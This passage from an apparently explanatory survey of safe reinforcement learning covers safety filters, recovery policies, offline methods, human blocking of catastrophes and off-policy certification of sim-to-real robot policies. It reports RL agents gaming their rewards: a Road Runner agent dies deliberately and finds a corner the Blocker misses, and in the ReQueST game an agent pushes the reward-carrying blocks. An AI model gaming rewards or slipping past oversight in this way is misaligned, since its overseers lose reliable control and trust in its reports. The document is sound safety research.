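Building a perfect filter requires knowing the states from which the robot can stay safe for ever. These can be calculated exactly for systems with up to about six state variables, but the simulated car that Oh and colleagues tested had more than 40 observations, so they used a simulator to learn approximate filters. One filter used a neural network to estimate danger. The other simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop.

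In two driving tasks with five training runs each, the filter that simulated ahead prevented every violation. The neural filter allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. The violation counts cover only the training of the driving policy, after the filter had been learned. The car drove in the simulator itself, so the results do not show how well the filter would work with a sim-to-real gap.

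### Removing the filter after training

The theorem by Oh and colleagues applies only if the same filter stays on at deployment. With the filter in place, proposing a dangerous action has the same result as proposing the safe action that replaces it, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safe action and may keep proposing the dangerous one.

Hamilton and colleagues measured how much this dependence matters once the filter is removed. In their main example, a small spacecraft had to dock with another without approaching too fast. They trained ten agents in each setting and tested each agent 100 times. Some agents received a small penalty whenever the filter intervened. The table gives the share of successful dockings for agents trained with PPO and a filter that simulates a backup controller.

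| Task and training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Two dimensions, penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Three dimensions, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Three dimensions, penalty | 0.89 | 0.92 |

In two dimensions, most of the agents' apparent skill depended on the filter. The penalty reduced this dependence but did not remove it. On a simpler pendulum task, agents succeeded every time with or without the filter. Agents' dependence on the filter also varied with the random starting point, so a result from a single agent is weak evidence about a training method.

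These results support SAILR's decision to penalise interventions and explain why its guarantee without the filter depends on how well the agent has solved the penalised problem. Leaving the filter on avoids this dependence, but Wagener and colleagues point out that this is not always possible, because a filter may rely on resources available only during training, such as enough computing power to plan ahead at every step.

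Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained without a filter, but with a penalty for each violation, were consistently among the best once deployed. For teams that cannot tolerate violations during training, the best choice was a filter with a penalty for interventions. Agents also learned better with filters that switched to a backup at the last moment than with filters that made small corrections continually, probably because the agents saw more varied situations.

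They also reran earlier studies from the original code and found that the safe methods had often faced easier starting conditions or had better-tuned settings. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for this, which is a reason to be careful with comparisons in this field.

### Resets and emergency stops

SOOPER learns in episodes, and the robot returns to a starting position after each one. If a worker needs three minutes to bring the warehouse robot back, 200 episodes require ten hours of resets. The trip back also carries risks that the episode's safety budget does not include. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem and mention a 2017 method with safety guarantees that required a manual reset at every time step.

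Many backup policies also depend on the robot being able to stop. SAILR's point robot slows down, VSRL's rules rely on braking, and the simulated car in Oh and colleagues' tests is safe once it stands still. MASE, a method from 2023, assumes an emergency stop that works in any state. Wendl and colleagues call this restrictive because it amounts to stopping time. A slow robot in an empty aisle nearly meets this assumption, but a walking robot in mid-step does not, nor does a car on a motorway, where stopping may itself cause a crash.

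When the intervention is an external kill switch, which the agent cannot choose to trigger, SAILR's guarantee holds only if the agent has an action that avoids the switch in every state where it might trigger. Otherwise the agent may reach states where an intervention is certain whatever it does, so it can learn nothing from the penalty.

### What each method presupposes

| Method | Safe behaviour available at the start | Knowledge of the environment | Further conditions |
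|---|---|---|---|
| SAILR | Backup policy that is safe from the starting position | Estimate of each action's risk under the backup; list of unsafe states | An action that avoids intervention always exists |
| SOOPER | Policy within budget in every plausible model | Initial model with bounded error; limits on how fast the dynamics change | Resets between episodes |
| Sampled models (Vignola and colleagues) | At least one policy below budget by a margin in every plausible model | Initial model with bounded error | Resets; enough samples |
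| AlwaysSafe | None, because it computes a safe policy from the model | Exact model of everything that affects cost | Finite number of states; resets |
| VSRL | Safe starting state and rules that always leave a safe action | Correct model of how the robot and hazards move | Object detector with a known maximum error |
| Perfect filter (Oh and colleagues) | Safe starting state and a safe replacement for every unsafe action | Largest set of states in which the robot can stay safe | Same filter at deployment |

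A team can check some of these conditions before the robot does anything dangerous. It can measure braking distances on an empty floor and test an object detector on photographs from the warehouse. Other conditions are much harder to check, such as the limit on how complicated the dynamics can be, or the claim that a cautious policy is safe in every plausible model. For those, the team must rely on its understanding of the machine and the data it already has.

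## What do recorded data and human supervision add, and what do they cost?

The warehouse team may already have driving records that include collisions, and workers who can tell when a robot is about to hit something. An agent can learn what is dangerous from either source, without an exact model or a proof. But somebody has to produce the examples of danger, and doing so may damage equipment, take hours of labour or both.

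### A safety layer fitted to random driving

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, build a safety filter from earlier rollouts and call it a safety layer. It tracks a measurable quantity *c̄*(*s*) that must stay below a limit *C* at every step, such as the temperature in a data centre or the robot's closeness to a shelf. A small neural network *g* learns how strongly each part of the action changes that quantity:

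$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a.$$

If the predicted value exceeds the limit, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back:

$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a - C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right\}.$$

Suppose the robot is 30 centimetres from a shelf and must stay at least 10 centimetres away. The network predicts that each metre per second of commanded speed will bring the robot 25 centimetres closer in the next step. The policy outputs 1.2 metres per second, which would take the robot right up to the shelf, so the layer lowers the command to 0.8.

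Dalal and colleagues collected the data in simulation by starting the agent in random places and having it act at random. They ran 1,000 episodes per task and ended each one at the first violation, so a task could produce up to 1,000 violations. In the longest task, the episodes total up to 12.5 hours of driving.

They then trained policies with the layer on four tasks, two with a ball in a bounded space and two with a spaceship between walls. They counted no violations in ten training runs per task. When they instead penalised the agent for going near a wall, many episodes ended in violations at every setting they tried. The layer also sped up learning, because episodes no longer ended early at a wall.

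The count of zero excludes the random driving. Dalal and colleagues compare that stage to real systems in which a conservative backup controller takes over at a warning limit. A data centre can set its warning temperature well below the temperature that damages servers, so exceeding the warning temperature does no harm. A warehouse robot has less margin because it needs space to stop.

Companies could use existing logs instead, but the logs may lack variety. When the experimenters held one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked worse. Records of careful, repetitive driving might have the same weakness.

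The formula assumes that only one constraint matters at a time and that correcting a single action is enough to prevent a violation. In the tests, corners caused no trouble even though two walls meet there, and a margin at each wall gave the spaceship time to slow down. A heavily loaded robot would need a wider margin.

### Recovery RL: crashing on purpose

Some dangers take many steps to develop, so a one-step prediction misses them. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use a safety critic, a value function that estimates the chance of a future violation:

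$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\right].$$

Here *c* is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and the discount γ_risk gives less weight to violations further in the future. When the critic's estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy acts instead. In one navigation task γ_risk was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3, so recovery would begin about five steps before a certain collision.

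SAILR starts with a backup policy, whereas Recovery RL learns one from recorded violations, which the experimenters caused deliberately. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the tasks where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random errors to its movements. The simulated datasets held 8,000 to 20,000 transitions each, of which 363 to 3,466 contained violations.

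They did the same on a physical surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The dataset had 6,000 transitions, 649 of which contained violations. The experimenters had at least planned these collisions and could choose what the robot hit. A warehouse team could pad its shelves and drive the robot slowly, but the robot may learn little about fast collisions from slow ones.

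Recovery RL did much worse on the block-lifting task without pretraining on the deliberate crashes. Stopping later updates to the critic and recovery policy hurt performance much less. The method still performed well with 1,000 of the 20,000 transitions, which would include only about 18 violations if they were as frequent as in the full set.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during learning. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and three times as high on the physical robot. It still had violations. In at least 95% of those in the basic block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already active, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery failed. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was inactive in all of them. Calling a human when the critic signals danger might therefore have prevented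 many of the simulated violations, but none of those on the physical robot.

A related method, SQRL, also rejects actions that its safety critic rates as too risky, and adds a Lagrangian penalty. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) classes SQRL as a method that needs additional training tasks. The violations then happen in those earlier tasks, which helps only if those tasks are less dangerous than the real one.

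### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline safe reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and never acts during training, so training itself can't cause an accident. One of SOOPER's starting policies was trained this way.

An offline agent can't test its estimates by acting. Suppose the records contain thousands of slow turns past a shelf and no fast ones. The Q functions still produce estimates for a fast turn, and may wrongly predict a high reward and a low cost. Maximising reward steers the policy towards such errors. An agent learning on the floor would try the turn, hit the shelf and correct its estimate, but an offline agent keeps the error until deployment. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions, which also limits how far it can improve on them.

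The usual benchmark is Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL). It has 38 simulated tasks covering robot control, navigation and driving, according to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods, including their own, FOCAL, on 26 of these tasks. The table counts the tasks on which average cost stayed within the limit. Rewards are scaled so that 0 matches the worst recorded run and 1 the best.

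| Method | How it learns from the data | Tasks within limit, of 26 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Imitates all recorded runs | 0 | 0.53 |
| BCQ-Lag | Stays near recorded actions and puts a price on cost | 1 | 0.60 |
| COptiDICE | Constrains how often the policy visits costly situations | 2 | 0.50 |
| CDT | Predicts actions that fit a requested reward and cost | 10 | 0.49 |
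| CPQ | Penalises unsafe and unfamiliar actions | 12 | 0.09 |
| LSPC | Imitates, with more weight on promising actions | 15 | 0.51 |
| FISOR | Sets different goals for safe and unsafe states | 26 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | Does the same, with a faster policy | 26 | 0.46 |

FISOR and FOCAL both estimate whether the agent can still avoid every future violation from its current state. If it can, they optimize for reward. Otherwise, they try to reduce the violation. At deployment, FOCAL generates several actions similar to recorded ones, discards those it estimates to be unsafe, and picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

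A policy can meet the cost limit while achieving very little. CPQ met the limit on all nine driving tasks but earned less reward than the worst recorded run, and FOCAL earned almost no reward on two tasks where a car had to press buttons. A method can also meet the limit on average while some of its policies exceed it. On one navigation task, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 of the limit across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10, so at least one of the three policies must have exceeded the limit.

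These methods still need a cost for every recorded step, and somebody has to define it. *DexDICE* (2026) trains without costs or rewards, using ten examples of good performance, ten examples of safe behaviour and the rest of the unlabelled data. It met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, ask for two simpler judgements: which of two short clips looks safer, and whether the cost of a whole run went over budget. A network learns from the clip comparisons to score complete runs, and the policy then imitates the runs with the highest scores. To decide how many to keep, the algorithm checks 200 randomly chosen runs that are labelled as over or within budget. It certifies a selection if these runs show, with at most a 10% chance of a wrong certificate, that no more than a quarter of the selected runs were unsafe. The strictest selection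 keeps the top 15% of runs. It contains about 30 of the 200 labelled runs, and at most four of those can be over budget if the selection is to be certified.

The policies met the budget on 12 of 15 tasks, as many as policies that imitated only runs known to be safe. The algorithm could certify its selection of training data on only four tasks, and reported that it could not do so on the others. The certificate does not cover the policy. Even perfectly filtered data did not guarantee safety. On a swimming task, policies that imitated only safe runs had an average cost of 37 against a budget of 20. One likely reason is that small copying errors take the agent into states that the safe runs never visited.

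Haroon and Fleming generated all their labels from the benchmark's own cost function, so the experiments did not test whether people can make these judgements reliably.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A supervisor can supply examples of danger without letting accidents happen. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari games and replace any action that would lead to a catastrophe. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The program stored every decision, and a neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person. The Blocker then permanently took over from the person.

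Two of the researchers supervised, for 4.5 hours per game at reduced speed. For each game, they chose a catastrophe that a player could avoid at the last moment. In Pong it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. Without supervision, agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

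In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had been rewarded for causing catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. An earlier Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer. That position looked unlike the training examples, and the Blocker failed to prevent the death. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in their 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the network, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

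Removing the Blocker after training would not have been safe either. Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes, but whose actions nobody blocked, kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, this happened because the network sometimes forgot what it had learned about the danger as it continued to learn. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions only when the researchers turned off learning and removed the randomness from its choices.

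The labour required is roughly

$$\text{time} = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where *t*_human is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and *N*_cat is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours.

Supervision takes longer when the agent is already good at avoiding danger. Once the Pong agent had learned to do so, attempts became so rare that ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have required 110 days of continuous labelling, or more than 300 eight-hour shifts. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year to cover all the ledges an agent might fall from. They suggest using agents that look for catastrophes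 early on, so that the supervisor quickly sees enough of them, but on a warehouse floor this would depend on the supervisor catching every attempt.

### ReQueST: judging imagined behaviour

People can also judge imagined accidents instead of real ones. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). The algorithm fits a model to recorded behaviour, uses it to generate imagined rollouts, and asks a person to rate them. It looks for especially informative rollouts, such as those its current reward estimate may rate too highly. In the original tests, a program supplied the ratings, and the data for the model came from random, possibly unsafe exploration.

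Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people in a 3D game. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. The work took these steps:

1. Twenty contractors explored the platform for eight hours each, with instructions to go everywhere and avoid falling.
2. A network learned from their 15,000 recordings to predict what the agent would see after a series of actions.
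3. A contractor watched 500 imagined clips and drew a curve for each, high when the agent approached an apple and very low when it came near the edge.
4. The algorithm generated another 200 clips that its reward estimate rated very high or very low, and a contractor rated those too.
5. In the game itself, the agent repeatedly imagined 128 random action sequences and carried out the first half of the best one.

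ReQueST required 160 hours of labour for exploring and 10 for rating. The finished agent collected two of the three apples on average and rarely fell. A standard agent learned to collect all three, but fell more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. Overall, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and contractors' mistakes caused every fall during its training.

When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings of falls and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before. It didn't need to see accidents, because the contractors rated the states just before them. This is the main difference from Recovery RL, which learned from hundreds of real collisions. But the method works only if danger is visible as it approaches, and a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor gets no warning before it opens its gripper.

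In another version of the game, the agent could raise its own reward by pushing blocks that carried the reward signal. The standard agent learned to push the blocks and barely did the task. Only ReQueST could do the task, because people had marked contact with the blocks as bad.

The test does not show whether the method would work on a robot. Apples sometimes flickered in and out of the predicted images, and long predictions could degrade into patches of colour. The agent also learned to trigger a hand-written bonus for eating an apple by walking up to one and turning away. Planning a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward network's settings by running agents in the game that stood in for the real world, which a team with a dangerous machine could not do.

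### Human corrections in robot learning

Recent work on real robots uses people mainly to speed up learning. In HIL-SERL, an operator watches a robot arm practise and takes control when it struggles. The corrections go into the replay buffer with the robot's own experience. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) credits the method with strong results on dexterous tasks but criticises it for treating all steps of a corrected run alike, so the robot may learn the mistake as well as the correction.

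In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to intervene when the robot had stopped making progress, which is different from intervening to prevent harm. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. The participants already knew how to operate robots remotely, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation.

Complicated machines are even harder to correct. *ROVE* (2026) treats corrections of humanoid robots as mixed in quality, and cites earlier work in which the handover itself caused sudden jumps in a robot hand's position. *OHP-RL* (2026) adds that methods that only imitate corrections are limited by the quality and coverage of those corrections.

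Constant supervision also tires people. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a "human bottleneck" in which fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long a robot can train. One remedy is to generate extra examples from a few corrections. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes a system that does this around the states where a robot failed.

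Another option is to automate most of the corrections. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect unproductive exploration and return the robot to a more promising state. On real manipulation tasks, it reduced human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6% compared with earlier methods. The follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), still kept a human override as a separate safety layer. Its intervention rate counts the steps that a person controlled, so it excludes time an operator spends only watching. The saving in labour may therefore be smaller than the drop in interventions, and fewer interventions don't necessarily mean that the robot caused less damage.

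### What the examples of danger cost

| Method | Human labour | Violations recorded | Outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | No labelling | Up to 1,000 per task, in simulation | Predictions may be wrong, so corrections may fail |
| Recovery RL | Setting up deliberate collisions | 649 on the physical robot; 363 to 3,466 per simulated task | Critic may miss the danger, so recovery never starts |
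| FOCAL | Defining a cost for every recorded step | Those already in the dataset | Cost estimates become unreliable |
| Certified curation | 200 judgements of whole runs, plus clip comparisons | Those already in the dataset | Imitation errors may lead to unfamiliar states |
| Human blocking | 4.5 hours per game | About 120 blocked attempts in Pong, with no actual catastrophe | Blocker may let unfamiliar accidents through |
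| ReQueST | 170 hours | Contractors' mistakes only, and not needed | Imagined rollouts become blurred or wrong |
| Robot corrections | Operator present during training | Studies mainly count interventions | Operator must notice the problem in time |

The hours are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. ReQueST's 170 hours covered a small platform with one obvious hazard, and a warehouse has many more situations to explore. Some of the labour can be reused. The Pong Blocker protected several different agents, so a team trying new learning algorithms would need human supervision only once. Changing the environment takes more work. Rahtz and colleagues trained a separate predictive network for each of their six versions of the game.

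Deliberate collisions and blocked actions can also provide information about rare states. According to the theory of interactive learning, an agent may never get this information from ordinary driving. But people choose which accidents to stage or imagine, so the data will probably lack hazards that nobody thought of, such as oil on the floor.

A policy trained offline has never acted before its first deployment. As Rahtz and colleagues point out, a team without a simulator may be able to estimate the policy's safety only by running it in the real environment and risking an accident. Production data can help test the policy, but they too mostly record the previous controller's choices.

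## Can a policy trained in simulation be certified before it acts in the real world?

A policy trained in simulation, like one trained offline, has no real-world safety record when a team first deploys it. This problem is common in robotics, where engineers often train a policy in simulation and then put it on hardware, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes. Guarantees about training don't solve it. SPiDR's theorem holds if the penalty is large enough, but it doesn't establish whether the penalty was large enough for a particular trained policy in a particular real environment. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, say that the decision to deploy is now based on unquantified judgement or on trials of the very policy whose safety is in doubt.

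Dejavu tests whether a policy trained in simulation can safely replace a known safe policy already running in the real system. It uses the old policy's rollouts to estimate the new policy's safety cost, and deploys the new policy only if a cautious upper estimate of that cost is within the safety budget.

### Judging a new policy from old records

Suppose the warehouse robot's old policy takes 10% of corners fast, at random, and the candidate would take 30% fast. In 1,000 recorded corners, the old policy had 4 collisions in 100 fast corners and 9 in 900 slow ones. The candidate would take corners fast three times as often and slowly 0.78 times as often, so each fast collision counts as 3 and each slow one as 0.78. The weighted total for the candidate is 19 collisions per 1,000 corners, against 13 for the old policy.

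Over a whole rollout the weights multiply, because each action also affects which states come next. If π is the old policy and π̃ the candidate, the weight after step *t* is

$$w_t = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)},$$

and the candidate's expected cost in the real environment *p* is

$$J_{p,c}(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w_t\, c_t\right],$$

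where the average is over rollouts of the old policy. This is per-decision importance sampling. Each cost gets a weight based only on the actions up to that point, since later actions cannot have caused it. The transition probabilities cancel out of the ratio because the floor's physics is the same for both policies, so nobody needs to know them.

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses importance weights to put a lower bound on a new policy's expected return without running it. Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) turns that bound into a safety test for deployment.

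### Small differences add up

If the candidate policy takes each recorded action 1.2 times as often as the old policy, a rollout's weight after 20 steps is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, so it counts as much as 38 rollouts with a weight of 1. After 100 steps the weight is about 83 million.

Weights average one over all rollouts, so if a few are very large, many others must be close to zero. If the old policy picks left or right with equal probability and a candidate picks left 60% of the time, each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 for left or 0.8 for right. The mean squared weight largely determines how noisy the estimate is, and here it is about 2 after 20 steps, 50 after 100 and 10¹⁷ after 1,000. Long tasks therefore need enormous amounts of data unless the candidate stays very close to the old policy.

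Dejavu's usual training procedure penalises the candidate for moving away from the old policy. The test also caps each cumulative weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments, so a weight of 38 would become 2.7. The statistical bound requires a limit on weighted costs, which the cap provides. But the cap can only lower the estimated cost, which can make the candidate look safer than it is. Thomas and colleagues also cut off very large values, but they bound reward from below, so the cutoff makes their estimate more cautious.

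### A bound that can be checked at any time

A low average could still be luck. Dejavu guards against this with a betting confidence sequence. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, rollout by rollout, that the candidate's cost is below the budget. Each rollout multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(m - Y),$$

where *Y* is the rollout's weighted cost as a share of the largest possible value, *m* is the budget on the same scale, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler sets before seeing the rollout.

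With *m* = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a cost-free rollout multiplies the money by 1.05, and a worst-case rollout multiplies it by 0.55. The gambler needs 62 cost-free rollouts in a row to reach 20 units, and one worst-case rollout wipes out the gains from about 12 of them.

If the candidate's true cost is at or above the budget, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The candidate therefore passes a test with a 5% error rate once the gambler has 20 units. More generally, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. Running the same game for every possible value of *m* gives the upper bound on the cost, which is the highest value that the bets have not yet ruled out.

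The guarantee limits the chance of ever being wrong, so the team can check after each batch of rollouts and stop as soon as the candidate passes. An ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so a team that kept checking one until the candidate passed would make mistakes more often than the stated error rate.

### One error budget for an unlimited series of tests

A robot that keeps improving must be tested repeatedly, and the error rates of the tests add up. Thomas and colleagues allowed a chance δ of accepting a bad policy at each iteration, and wrote that the chance of accepting at least one over *k* iterations was at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to *k*δ. At δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 iterations, so it no longer guarantees anything.

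Dejavu instead divides one fixed allowance α into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which never add up to more than the whole. Each share covers the period between one deployment and the next. Before collecting that period's rollouts, Dejavu splits the share among the candidates it may test. Later tests have smaller error rates and so need stronger evidence, but the number of rollouts needed grows slowly. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the gambler's target from 20 to 1,000 units, which takes about 2.3 times as many rollouts at the same rate of growth.

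When a candidate passes, Dejavu reuses that test's error rate for the next test. This is valid because the guarantee limits the chance of making any mistake at all. Passing a safe candidate uses up none of the allowed error, and if an unsafe candidate passes, the guarantee has already failed and later tests cannot make it fail again. If every candidate passes, the error rate for each test therefore settles at about 65% of α instead of shrinking to zero. After a refusal, Dejavu keeps the rollouts and tests the next candidate on them.

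Tangri and Calliess prove that the chance of ever deploying a policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget is at most α plus the chance that the first policy was unsafe. In their experiments, these two terms were 7.5% and 2.5%, so the bound was 10%. A team with a dangerous machine would probably want a lower figure, which would require more data.

### What a bad simulator changes

The test uses real-world rollouts of the old policy, not the simulator's physics. If every simulator omits a patch of oil, those rollouts still contain the skids it causes, provided the robot drives there. A bad simulator only makes the candidate policies worse, so they need more data to certify or never pass.

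The amount of data depends on the slack *s*, which is the budget minus the candidate's true cost. Ignoring constants, and costs beyond the end of the recording, the expected number of rollouts with well-chosen bets is of order

$$\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\;\max\left\{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2},\; \frac{\Gamma}{s}\right\}.$$

Here α is the error rate of this test, σ² is the variance of the weighted cost, and Γ is the gap between the largest possible weighted cost and the budget. Halving the slack at least doubles the data needed, and nearly quadruples it when the variance dominates. Training with a stricter budget in the simulator increases the slack, while a larger sim-to-real gap can reduce it.

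In one experiment, the largest possible weighted cost was about 272 and the budget was 5. The lower bound that Tangri and Calliess prove implies that a candidate with a true cost of 2.5 would need at least 850 rollouts on average to pass the first test. One with a true cost of 4 would need at least 2,100, twice the maximum for a single test. Many safe candidates therefore fail only because their true cost is too close to the budget.

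### What the guarantee assumes

Dejavu's first policy must be safe, either by construction or according to its own rollouts. A policy checked by rollouts has already acted, so Dejavu needs a safe policy to start with, as do methods that switch to a safe policy during learning.

The team must know the probability that each policy gives to each action, and the old policy must sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. Records from a hand-written controller that always brakes at the same point can't show what happens when the vehicle brakes later. If the candidate uses actions missing from the records, the estimate leaves out any harm they would cause, which also makes the candidate look safer than it is.

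The weights must also stay below the cap. If the cap cuts any of them, the theorem no longer strictly applies.

A team that tests a candidate policy on the current policy's production data cannot also use those rollouts to train or choose the candidate, because a candidate fitted to them could look safe just because it matches chance outcomes in them. The team therefore cannot use them to correct its simulator either. Thomas and colleagues split their data, using a fifth to find a candidate and the rest to test it.

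Finally, the rollouts must be independent, with starting states drawn from the same distribution and physics that don't change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many production systems run without resets and change over time. A certificate obtained on the dry summer floor doesn't cover a wet floor in November. The certificate also limits only the average cost.

### Dejavu on three benchmarks

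The three tests used a second simulator as the production environment and made the training simulator deliberately too optimistic. Each task had 20 training runs.

| | Running robot | Navigation | Icy lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of cost for each step | Faster than 3.21 m/s | Close to a wall or inside a danger zone | Spent on ice |
| Safety budget (discounted) | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Production compared with the simulator | Motors 10–30% stronger, body up to 10% lighter | Motors 10–30% stronger, commands one step late | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% |
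| Production steps used, on average | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
| Average weight after the cap | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Dejavu met its lifetime safety requirement on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other two safe methods, SPiDR and the test by Thomas and colleagues. Constrained policy optimization, trained directly in production, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the budget. SPiDR used no production data for training, but the experimenters tuned its penalty in the production environments. Twenty runs are few for checking a 10% failure rate, because a method with a true failure rate of 20% would still fail in two or fewer of them about a fifth of the time.

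The last row of the table is not 1.00, which means the cap cut some weights and the assumption of bounded weights did not fully hold. On the running task, if the lost weight were spread evenly over the run, the cap could in the worst case leave out about 20 units of cost, four times the budget. This is unlikely, because the robot would have to incur costs throughout the affected rollouts. Separate test runs that measured the true cost of the deployed policies are better evidence of safety on this task than the theorem.

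For a robot that receives 20 commands per second, 9.57 million steps is about 133 hours of driving. The robot does useful work in that time under a policy already known to be safe, so collecting the data is much less of a burden than taking the same number of exploratory steps. But the experimenters trained the first policies for the running and navigation tasks with a much stricter budget, which they chose by testing in the harshest production conditions. A real team could not run those tests without some risk.

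The older test stayed safe in this comparison but barely improved its policy. In the original experiments by Thomas and colleagues, the exact version needed 900 rollouts to improve a policy safely in a simple task of driving a car up a hill. An approximate version could guarantee improvements with as few as 50, but relied on statistical assumptions that are not strictly true. Wrong acceptances stayed below 0.6% on that task, against an allowed 5%, and there were none on a small grid or in an advertising problem based on real company data. Those tests only required reward to stay above the old policy's level. They are weaker evidence about machines that can injure people, because an unsuitable advertisement does little harm.

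### Limiting the change in advance

Dejavu needs new production data for most of its tests. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, instead give a bound before the new policy is even trained. They require that the new policy never takes any action more than α times as often as the safe one. (This α is a ratio of at least 1, not an error rate.) Any particular accident over *T* steps is then at most α^*T* times as likely as before, so

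$$P(\text{violation under the new policy}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T,$$

where ε_base bounds the chance of a violation in one run of the safe policy. This is stricter than a limit on average cost. At every step, the method replaces the new policy's action probabilities with the closest ones that respect the ratio.

The bound assumes that every step reaches the maximum ratio, so the factor of 38 from the earlier example applies to any 20-step run, whatever the robot does. In a simulated navigation task with at most 21 steps, about 10,000 runs of the safe policy gave ε_base = 0.009. The bound rose to 0.1 at α = 1.12 and to 1, which guarantees nothing, at about α = 1.25. At α = 1.12, the robot reached its goal only about 2% faster. Cloete and colleagues had already made the robot take decisions one-tenth as often to keep *T* small.

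The actual risk was much lower than the guaranteed bound. Bounds based on 1,000 test runs of each new policy stayed at about 0.025 up to α = 1.25. At α = 100, a policy trained without regard to the hazard drove through it on average, while one trained under the ratio limit still had a measured bound of 0.025. But measuring these bounds required running the new policies, which a certificate is supposed to avoid.

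*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) limits how far training can change a policy's neural network. The method needs a finite list of states in which every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state is labelled. Starting from a safe policy, it computes a range for each network parameter such that any combination of values within the ranges still ranks a safe action first in every listed state. Training on a new task can then use any gradient-based algorithm, as long as it moves the parameters back into their ranges after each update.

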